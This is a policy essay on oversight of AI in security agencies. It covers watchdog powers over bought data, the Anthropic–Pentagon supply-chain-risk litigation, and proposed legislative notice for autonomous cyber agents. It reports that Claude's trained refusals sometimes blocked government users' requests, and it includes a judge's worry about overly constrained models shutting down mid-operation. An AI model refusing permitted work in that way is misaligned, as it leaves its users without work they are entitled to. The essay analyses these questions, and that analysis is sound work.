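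Interface, a European policy research group, surveyed oversight practitioners from eleven democracies about security agencies' purchases of commercial data. Only one national delegation said it is told when an agency signs a new contract, and none had binding power to delay or block one. Most said they could not report publicly on how much commercial data the agencies can access. The survey is good evidence of what the watchdogs can and cannot do, but it does not show how much data the agencies buy.

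Most of the watchdogs had a mandate to inspect how agencies share data with partners at home and abroad, but none had inspected transfers involving commercial data, which counts against the watchdogs as well as the law. Interface therefore called for "less credulous oversight activity" as well as legal reform.

Supporters of general law have a good reply, which is to apply their principle consistently. If buying someone's location history reveals as much as tracking their phone, an agency should need a warrant for either. Interface recommends new warrant requirements like this, along with a compulsory inventory of databases, including those that agencies consult on a company's servers. It would also let watchdogs compel companies to provide information. These changes don't require a statute on AI, but anyone who supports them accepts that existing law is not enough.

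The same reply could cover data that an agency already holds lawfully. The European Court of Human Rights treated examining intercepted material as more intrusive than collecting it, so a law that matches its safeguards to the level of intrusion would require a fresh justification when software begins to rank people from old records. GCHQ says its staff already make an assessment at that point, but this assessment is internal, and the watchdog may audit it afterwards.

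The campaign group Privacy International objects that general law also applies less widely than its name implies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, complained that British governments keep exempting intelligence agencies from rules on AI. A companion report found that the agencies can obtain exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. The European Union's AI Act, as Horsley notes, exempts national security tools altogether.

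Privacy International had to infer much of what the British agencies do from limited public information and from practice in other countries. Its account of the law does not depend on such inference, and it undermines the argument that agencies need no AI rules of their own because general law already covers them. The surveillance statutes then have to provide nearly all the legal limits. IPCO's remit reflects this reliance on surveillance law. IPCO (2025) describes its interest in AI as specifically the use of AI with investigatory powers, so it may have no reason to examine a tool that an agency uses without those powers.

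### Advice without orders

Even a well-informed watchdog usually has to persuade others to act. The British panel only advises, and IPCO says the panel's advice cannot constrain the judicial commissioners. The Commissioner does not have to ask for that advice either. Computer Weekly understood that he had not consulted the panel before approving a secret order against Apple in January 2025, after which the company withdrew an encryption service from Britain. IPCO says much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how often anyone follows it.

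Watchdogs' recommendations sometimes change what agencies do. Norway's oversight committee repeatedly reported that the intelligence service was buying communications metadata without a clear legal basis, and concluded that the practice was unlawful. According to Interface, the defence ministry eventually indicated that it now applies the same procedures to these purchases as to openly available information. The Dutch watchdog criticised the handling of bought data in 2018 and again in 2024, and the government announced improvements in March 2025. In both countries, the purchases continued while the watchdogs repeated their criticism.

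GCHQ was similarly slow to deal with a more basic matter, its missing storage devices. Martin reported that the agency could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other devices, some of which may hold intercepted communications. IPCO said the underlying issues had come up several years earlier and it was disappointed with how long GCHQ had taken to investigate. GCHQ says it has since acted on all the recommendations. Retraining or withdrawing an AI system is harder than keeping track of storage devices, and an agency that depended on the system would have more reason to delay.

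One democratic argument against letting watchdogs give orders is that nobody elected them. An inspector who could halt any operation would be making security policy without answering to voters for the results. A recommendation leaves the decision with a minister, who does answer to voters. This works only if the minister reads the recommendation and the public or parliament learns what happened next. Some countries also give a watchdog binding power over particular decisions. In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, decides whether to approve the authorisations that come before him, as his *2025 Annual Report* describes.

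### Who can empty a watchdog

A watchdog's powers also depend on how secure its members' jobs are. In Britain, MI5 in effect helped to choose who would investigate it. IPCO had tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations. MI5 objected that his work with privacy groups raised doubts about whether he could be trusted with classified material, the Home Office refused him clearance, and IPCO abandoned the appointment. Computer Weekly reports that a court later found the refusal unfair.

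In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan five-member body that reviews US counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. That left one member and no quorum, which the board needs to issue reports in its own name.

Two of the three removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful. The government appealed, and that summer an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case. The statute gives members fixed terms but does not expressly limit the president's power to remove them, so the dispute was partly about whether Congress had protected them by implication. The removals took effect immediately, and the board lacked a quorum during the litigation.

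A report on the FBI's use of openly available information, released by the board's staff in 2025, gives an idea of what the public stands to lose. According to Interface, the staff confirmed that the FBI does not buy real-time, continuous location data, an assurance that outsiders cannot obtain for themselves. The staff also described several commercial search tools that the FBI uses, but left out others, including the facial recognition service Clearview AI.

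Supporters of the existing system can reply that this is a weakness in how the United States appoints its overseers, and that a legislature could itself choose, fund and dismiss the watchdog. That would make it harder for a president or prime minister to remove the watchdog's members. But the legislature would first have to pass such a law, and the American administration maintains that the Constitution lets the president remove officials who exercise executive power, whatever laws Congress has passed.

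## The case that the elected government should decide alone, and the dispute with Anthropic

The American administration's argument about dismissing officials rests on the broader idea that voters choose a government to run the state and can judge it fairly only if it makes the decisions itself. People who apply this idea to AI would let the elected government alone decide, within the law, which systems the security agencies use and for what, and would give no supplier or committee a veto.

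### One government to blame

Suppose a minister approves an operation, and it fails because a contract barred the agency from using a supplier's model for an essential task. The minister has to explain the failure to voters, who can remove the minister but not the company's directors. Bovens's "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, gets worse with every outsider who can veto a decision, because each can blame the others. If the government decides alone, voters at least know whom to hold responsible.

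A government also knows more than its suppliers about the intelligence behind an operation, what allies have promised, and what may happen if it does nothing. A company whose model runs on a classified network normally sees none of this, so it would be setting limits on operations it cannot observe. Companies might also set different limits, so an agency could do something with one model that the contract for another forbade. Those limits would change whenever a company changed owners or revised its policy.

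A similar objection applies to giving an intelligence committee a veto. A few members who could block operations in secret would be running security policy, and most voters could not remove them, because each member is elected by a single constituency. Members who had approved an operation would also be poor judges of it afterwards. The legislature as a whole has stronger powers that it can use openly, such as banning a use of AI by statute or refusing to fund it. On this view, the executive must obey such laws but does not need permission for each decision it makes under them.

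The argument is weakest when voters don't know what the government is doing. Voters get one vote every few years on everything a government has done, and they cannot judge a programme they have never heard of. A US president in a second term cannot stand again. Unelected officials, such as the president's appointed defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also make many of the decisions. The case for leaving decisions to the government is much stronger for uses of AI that it has announced than for those it keeps secret.

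### Rules the executive writes for itself

A government that decides alone can still set rules for its agencies. President Joe Biden did so in October 2024 with a national security memorandum on AI and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses of AI outright, including tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, and removing humans from a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

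It allowed other "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system and arrange for trained people to oversee it. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements in writing if they would get in the way of critical operations. Each agency also had to make an annual inventory of its high-impact systems.

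The hypothetical ranking tool would probably have been lawful under this framework. It scores everyone, so it does not single people out for their opinions, and the agency could have treated it as a high-impact use. Testing would then have produced the error rates that nobody outside the agency has. But an official at the agency that wanted the tool could have waived the testing.

These rules were a president's instructions to his own officials, so the next president could change them without a vote. Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he ordered a review of the policies made under it. These actions did not by themselves cancel the memorandum, but it is not safe to assume that the framework's bans are binding in December 2026.

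In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The instruction appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It matters to intelligence work because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The memorandum limited the restrictions that suppliers could place on the department's use of AI, unlike Biden's framework, which had restricted the agencies themselves.

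### Two restrictions that Anthropic would not drop

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

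These usage restrictions were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with its models. The Pentagon did not regard the restrictions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December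 to March.

Amodei defended the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The weapons argument is mostly technical and would no longer apply if tests showed that a later model was reliable enough. But the surveillance argument rests largely on a judgement about what a state should be able to do to its own people, and a software company has no special authority on that question.

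Michael's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto came from a meeting on 4 December where, by his account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and described the leaders' suggestion as an offer to allow exceptions. Even so, requiring a commander to call a company and wait for its answer is close to what most people would call a veto.

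Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account accepted by the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later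 observed that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a ban that, as worded, covered work unrelated to defence. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".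 OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late the same day (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the split. One statute, section 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive Pentagon systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Lin in San Francisco. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends every challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

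### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin suspended Trump's order and both of Hegseth's measures on 26 March while the case went on. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had done so without first giving it notice or a chance to respond.

The sequence of events did much to persuade Lin, who did not believe that a government that truly feared sabotage would have acted as this one did. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. He wrote in it that the risk from Anthropic had grown when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei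 about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

The government answered that it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. This argument is serious because a customer may well distrust a supplier that rejects a term the customer considers essential. But the same restrictions had been in force for two years without alarming anyone, and the federal court for the Northern District of California found no mention of a supply-chain risk until after the press had reported the dispute.

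She also ruled that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but he sent six identical letters without that explanation. Pentagon regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

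The government changed its account of the technical danger during the case. It first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but dropped this argument when it could not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company had no access to deployed models. It then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that at a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware.

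Opacity is a problem for any agency that relies on a language model, but it was a poor reason to exclude Anthropic in particular, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted, and Lin found that this was based only on the company's questions and public statements.

In her ruling, she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, she also ruled against orders from eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, that had ended their use of Anthropic's products. The Pentagon was already moving its classified work to OpenAI and Google. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's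 Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court takes the other side

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during an active military conflict.

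At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that the technology's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier might be enough to justify the supply-risk label. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. Much of the case depended on the meaning of a few verbs. The 2018 Act and the older section 3252 both list sabotage and malicious functions, but the Act ends its list with "otherwise manipulate" and section 3252 with "otherwise subvert". Anthropic argued that the Act's whole list implied bad intent, since Congress had written it with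 hostile states in mind.

The majority disagreed. As CCIA explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the test became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that builds limits into a model controls how the model works, whether or not it acts in good faith.

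The majority also thought that the Pentagon had enough evidence. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges in the majority relied on the facts that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way overseas. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

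This worry is stronger than the one about remote interference, which the government had abandoned in California. A model that learned in training to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on a classified network, without any signal from its maker. But the evidence that such refusals had endangered operations is weaker. The refusals that the government emphasized to Lin occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model on realistic tasks before approving it, which should expose many unwanted refusals, though probably not every one that an unusual operation might provoke.

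On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It concluded that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". This is the closest any judge in the litigation has come to endorsing the case for letting the elected government decide.

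Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same methods of interpretation and the Act's legislative history, she concluded that Congress had aimed the Act at "nefarious actors" who carry out subversive acts by deception. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a risk.

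Her warning bears directly on whether limits set by suppliers can survive. After this decision, a company can still refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it may also lose its work as a subcontractor, not just the contract it turned down. Few companies with shareholders will take that risk over a clause they cannot enforce.

### Two judgments about one quarrel

The difference in wording between the two statutes can explain why the courts disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech and fair notice, because both were looking at the same few weeks of events. However, Lin's case covered more government actions, including Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the Pentagon conceded had no basis in statute. The Washington case concerned a narrower power to keep a product out of the military's supply chain,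 where judges usually defer more to the government.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

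As long as both judgments stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. The agencies that Lin's judgment covers cannot act on Trump's ban.

### A refusal or a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The facts of the dispute fit that charge poorly. The Pentagon lost one company's agreement to two uses of its product, but a company that declines to sell does not change the government's legal powers. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them.

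The charge would be stronger if agencies had fewer or worse alternatives. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models. If all of them forbade the same use, an agency could not use the best technology for it even if the legislature had voted to allow it, and a few boards of directors would have decided a question of public policy. A restriction can also limit an agency more once it has built its work around one model and cannot switch quickly. These are good reasons for a government to keep several suppliers and agree on terms before it depends on any of them, but neither makes it necessary to punish a company that refuses.

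Forcing a supplier to sell would solve the government's problem more directly, but it would weaken the claim that nobody has to deal with the state on terms they find wrong. It might also work badly, because the Pentagon would depend on unwilling engineers for its model, and Michael had argued in his memorandum that the Pentagon could not safely rely on a supplier it distrusted.

A maker's knowledge of its own product is a better argument for restrictions based on reliability than for restrictions on mass surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing how it ran operations. Buyers of any dangerous machine take such warnings seriously. An elected government can check a claim about reliability with its own tests and overrule the maker if the model passes, but tests cannot settle whether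 the state should be able to track every citizen.

Suppose the supplier of the ranking tool forbids "mass surveillance" in its contract. The company might think the clause covers scoring every resident, while the agency's lawyers argue that scoring records the agency already holds is not surveillance. On a classified network, the company would probably never learn that the question had arisen. The two sides may argue over such a clause before they sign, but it gives the supplier little control afterwards.

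That argument has some democratic value, because Americans learned from Anthropic's public refusal that the Pentagon would not accept a contractual ban on using AI for mass surveillance of them. Lin treated the limits on the government's use of advanced AI as a matter of public concern, and no inspector-general or committee had put the issue before the public so plainly. But the public learns about these disputes this way only when a company has a reason to speak, and companies that want government contracts usually have a reason not to. Trade associations told the court that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's.

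Limits set by a supplier also protect only the people it chooses to protect. Anthropic's surveillance clause covered Americans. The same policy permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, so it did not protect a German or a New Zealander whose messages the NSA had intercepted. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. It could give up the last two next year, and voters would have no say in that either. A company's board also does worse than a defence secretary on Benn's last question, how the public can remove those in power, because a president can dismiss the secretary and voters can replace the president.

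A usage restriction is therefore best seen as a stopgap. It may temporarily prevent a harmful use or expose one, but it cannot give the public control over a security agency.

### What "lawful" leaves open

The Pentagon's term, "any lawful use", leaves the limits to the legislature wherever the legislature has made a decision, and most supporters of democracy would want the legislature to set them. A statute that forbids a use binds the agency regardless of what the contract allows, and a supplier that agrees to the term has not agreed to help anyone break the law.

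But often no law applies, as with much of the data that agencies buy. The ranking tool breaks no rule about collecting data, so a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" could not object to it. Amodei's complaint that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible is persuasive here, even if his company was the wrong body to fill the gap.

The public may also not know how the law is interpreted. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, for instance, rested on a secret court's reading of a statute about business records, which few people would have guessed from the text. A supplier that signed an "any lawful use" contract in 2012 could have ended up supporting that programme without being able to learn that the government considered it lawful.

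In practice, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. A court may correct them, but only if someone who knows about the programme brings a case. What an "any lawful use" term permits can therefore change when the government reinterprets its powers or a president withdraws an internal rule. Hegseth's supporters can fairly reply that legislators should close gaps in the law themselves, and that they left some gaps deliberately to give the agencies room to act. Both points depend on legislators knowing how the agencies interpret the law and what they do under that interpretation.

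The courts did not decide who should set the limits. Lin ruled that the government may not punish a company for arguing its case in public, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon may exclude a product because of the restrictions its maker puts on it. Neither court decided whether an agency may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. They also did not have to decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a model without its restrictions, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act. Congress could legislate on all three questions without conflicting with either ruling.

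## The case that legislatures must be told of each serious deployment

Members of Congress have to know what agencies are doing with AI before they can limit it. Supporters of a notification duty would require the executive to tell a cleared committee of elected members about each serious deployment, early enough for them to respond. Members would then not have to rely on leaks, lawsuits or an agency's good will to find out. The executive would still make the decision, and the committee could not veto it.

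### Notice within 72 hours

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues set out a detailed version of this idea. It applies to AI agents that can start a cyber operation on their own, if a state uses them offensively and the operation could affect civilian infrastructure. Suppose an agency plants an agent in a foreign port's computers and leaves it to decide when and how to disable the cranes. The executive would have to notify an intelligence committee within 72 hours of authorising the deployment.

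In a short notice, the executive would confirm that it had identified the unit that deployed the system and the commander responsible, and that someone had assessed whether the operation was proportionate. It would also state the scope of the targets and any foreseeable collateral effects, such as a power cut at a nearby hospital. The agency would keep the underlying evidence. The committee would review the matter and publish its finding with the secrets removed.

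A government could meet such a duty with a form letter, so the committee would also have the power to question, in closed session, the technical staff who had reviewed the deployment. Members could ask whether a reviewer had examined the authorisation record, what had been weighed in the proportionality assessment and how senior the person who approved it was. A false letter is easy to write, but several witnesses would struggle to keep a false story consistent under follow-up questions. If the executive sent no notice, a separate reporting duty would apply. Malik and colleagues call this reasoning a "design inference" and know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

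They also identify a serious loophole. As first drafted, the duty applied only once the executive had decided internally who was responsible for the deployment, so an executive could avoid the duty by never deciding. They propose attaching the duty to the authorisation itself, because an agency cannot run an operation without someone authorising it. The agency could still argue about whether a particular system counts as autonomous.

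The invented ranking tool would not trigger a notice under this proposal, because it does not attack anyone's network. Most of the software Horsley found in New Zealand would not trigger one either. A legislature that wanted to hear about such tools would need a wider trigger, such as any system that singles out people for surveillance. It would also have to define "deployment" carefully, because an agency might start hundreds of agents in a day, and a committee that received a notice for each would soon stop reading them. A sensible rule would require notice when officials approve a new kind of use or a large expansion of an existing one.

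### Patrols and alarms

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained why legislators might neglect routine inspections, or "police patrols". They argued that legislators rationally prefer to wait for other people to sound a "fire alarm" about a problem, because this takes much less time and effort.

Oversight that relies on complaints works badly for secret agencies, because the people affected seldom know they have anything to complain about. Usually the only people who could report a problem are the agency's own staff, who would risk their careers, and perhaps a supplier's engineers.

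Malik and colleagues accept that questioning reviewers in closed session is a form of patrol oversight, and that the theory predicts legislators will do too little of it. They answer that a dated notice serves as an alarm, because it gives legislators a limited duty to respond instead of an unlimited duty to look for problems. They leave open whether legislators would respond in practice.

Telling legislators about a deployment may not lead them to scrutinize it. A committee member wins few votes by studying a document that voters will never see. The executive can also make a notice almost useless. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises Congress, reported that observers had described some past notices to a few committee leaders as oral and often cursory. A dated, written notice would help a little, because if an operation later went wrong, colleagues could ask the members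 who had received the notice what they did about it.

### The bar on running operations

Many committees may not examine the operations that such a notice would describe. Malik and colleagues compared committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They asked whether each had a statutory right to secret material, could compel evidence, could meet in closed session, could publish findings and had a mandate that covered AI or cyber operations. All except India's had both a right to secret material and the power to meet in closed session.

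They first found this result encouraging, but then changed their minds. A 72-hour notice concerns a particular operation that is running or about to run, and several of the laws that give committees access to secrets exclude information about such operations. They attributed this to a political bargain in which governments accepted scrutiny in return for a promise that nobody would second-guess operations in progress. They concluded that at most one of the six, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive a notice, and then only for operations that the government runs as covert action.

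The table shows each country's rule, with Canada added. The British, Australian, Canadian and American entries are based on the statutes, and the others on Malik and colleagues.

| Country | Committee | Can it examine an operation that is still running? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Intelligence and Security Committee | Only if the prime minister asks it to, or if an agency or department volunteers the information |
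| Australia | Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | No, and finished or proposed operations are also excluded, with a narrow exception for retained telephone and internet data |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | No, and the government's instructions about the operation are also excluded |
| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Partly: the government may refuse to inform it, and the armed forces' cyber units are outside its remit |
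| India | Standing Committee on Defence | It has no statutory right to secret operational briefings |
| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | Yes, unless the minister decides that a review would harm national security |
| United States | House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes for covert action, but reports on military cyber operations go to other committees |

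The comparison overstates the limits on Britain's committee. Malik and colleagues say the committee can consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of anything still running. Section 2(3) of the UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013) makes this one of three alternative routes. The prime minister can also ask the committee to consider an operation, and the committee can consider information that an agency or department gives it voluntarily, even if the committee asked for it. Neither of these routes requires the operation to have ended.

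A British prime minister could therefore apparently start sending the committee 72-hour notices without a new law, and the next prime minister could just as easily stop. Parliament would probably have to amend the Act to make the notices compulsory, because a notice that a department had to send would no longer count as volunteered information.

Section 29 of Australia's Intelligence Services Act, as it stood in June 2022, bars the parliamentary intelligence committee from reviewing particular past, current or proposed operations by the main agencies (Parliament of Australia, *A. Functions of the Committee*). The committee also may not review their operational methods or activities that do not affect an Australian. But parliament lifted the bar on particular operations for one purpose, to let the committee assess the scheme under which the domestic security service and the federal police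 use retained telecommunications data. Parliament could make a similar exception for autonomous systems.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament also has less power over witnesses than the comparison suggests. Malik and colleagues credit it with the power to compel evidence, and they based their closed questioning on its practice. The committee takes evidence from ministers, agency heads and senior officials, who are unlikely to have tested the software themselves. In February 2026 the government was asked whether it would give the committee the power to summon witnesses and to sanction intelligence staff who mislead it. The minister, Dan Jarvis, offered neither, saying that current arrangements "remain fit for purpose" (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026).

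No independent person repeated the scoring, but Malik and colleagues tested it with three instances of a large language model, which worked separately and could not see the paper. The instances agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but they agreed poorly on which committees can compel evidence (0.24). They gave the same score as the human authors in only 53 per cent of cases, though they were within one step in 94 per cent.

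The answer from all three instances was that Britain's committee may not receive material on a running operation. This appears to be wrong, given the Act's voluntary route. Copies of one model are likely to share misreadings, as they seem to have done here, so their agreement is weak evidence. Malik and colleagues accept that the test does not replace a second human coder.

### What American law already requires

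In the United States, the legal authority for a cyber operation determines which congressional committees hear about it, and when. If the government means to influence events abroad while hiding its role, the operation is normally a covert action. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must approve a covert action in a written finding and report the finding to both intelligence committees before it starts. The Congressional Research Service notes that this duty extends to cyber capabilities used in a covert action.

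A president who tells only the eight congressional leaders must give them written reasons. Every 180 days, the president must either let the rest of the two committees see the finding or give new reasons for withholding it. The president can also act before telling anyone in Congress, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Malik and colleagues describe the restriction to eight leaders as lasting for a bounded period, but the president can renew it indefinitely.

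Military cyber operations are usually exempt from the covert-action rules. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* classifies a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity. The Pentagon therefore reports on it to the defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses), not to the intelligence committees.

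Malik and colleagues contrast two of the Pentagon's reporting duties. The U.S. Code requires it to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a lethal or capture operation against a specific person. For cyber operations, it requires only quarterly briefings covering all offensive and significant defensive operations from the previous three months. On their account, because each briefing covers so many operations together, no overseer sees a record of any particular deployment.

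This account leaves out two other duties. Since 2017 the U.S. Code has required written notice within 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation". The provision that Malik and colleagues cite on military cyber powers refers to this duty by section number. The duty covers attacks and defensive operations against a foreign country or terrorist group that American forces are not fighting, or are not fighting openly. The operation must carry at least a medium risk of harm such as collateral damage or political retaliation, though the defence secretary can add other cases. This duty was still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations*. The U.S. Code also requires notice within 48 hours after any cyber capability that has passed a legal review is used as a weapon.

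A narrower gap remains, because the 48 hours begin after the operation or the use, whereas the proposed 72 hours would begin when someone authorises the system. If an agent sat in the foreign port's network for a year, Congress might not be notified until it had finished. Neither 48-hour duty expressly requires the Pentagon to tell Congress that software chose the steps, and both require notice to the defence committees. Hacking to collect intelligence also falls outside the covert-action rules. A general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed covers it, but that duty has no fixed deadline.

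American law is stronger than the proposal in one respect, because the duty to report sensitive operations includes defensive ones. Malik and colleagues would exempt purely defensive tools so as not to discourage their use, but an agency could describe software that breaks into an attacker's server as defensive. To close the gap in US law, they would rewrite the quarterly briefing to cover each deployment. Congress could more easily amend the 2017 duty so that the reporting deadline for autonomous systems runs from authorisation and the intelligence committees receive a copy of each report.

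The proposal's main historical example is also uncertain. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Relying on a 2012 book by the journalist David Sanger, Malik and colleagues attribute the worm to the United States and Israel and state that no congressional committee heard about the operation before deployment. But American law already had procedures for telling Congress about covert actions in advance, though the president could limit that notice in extraordinary circumstances (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

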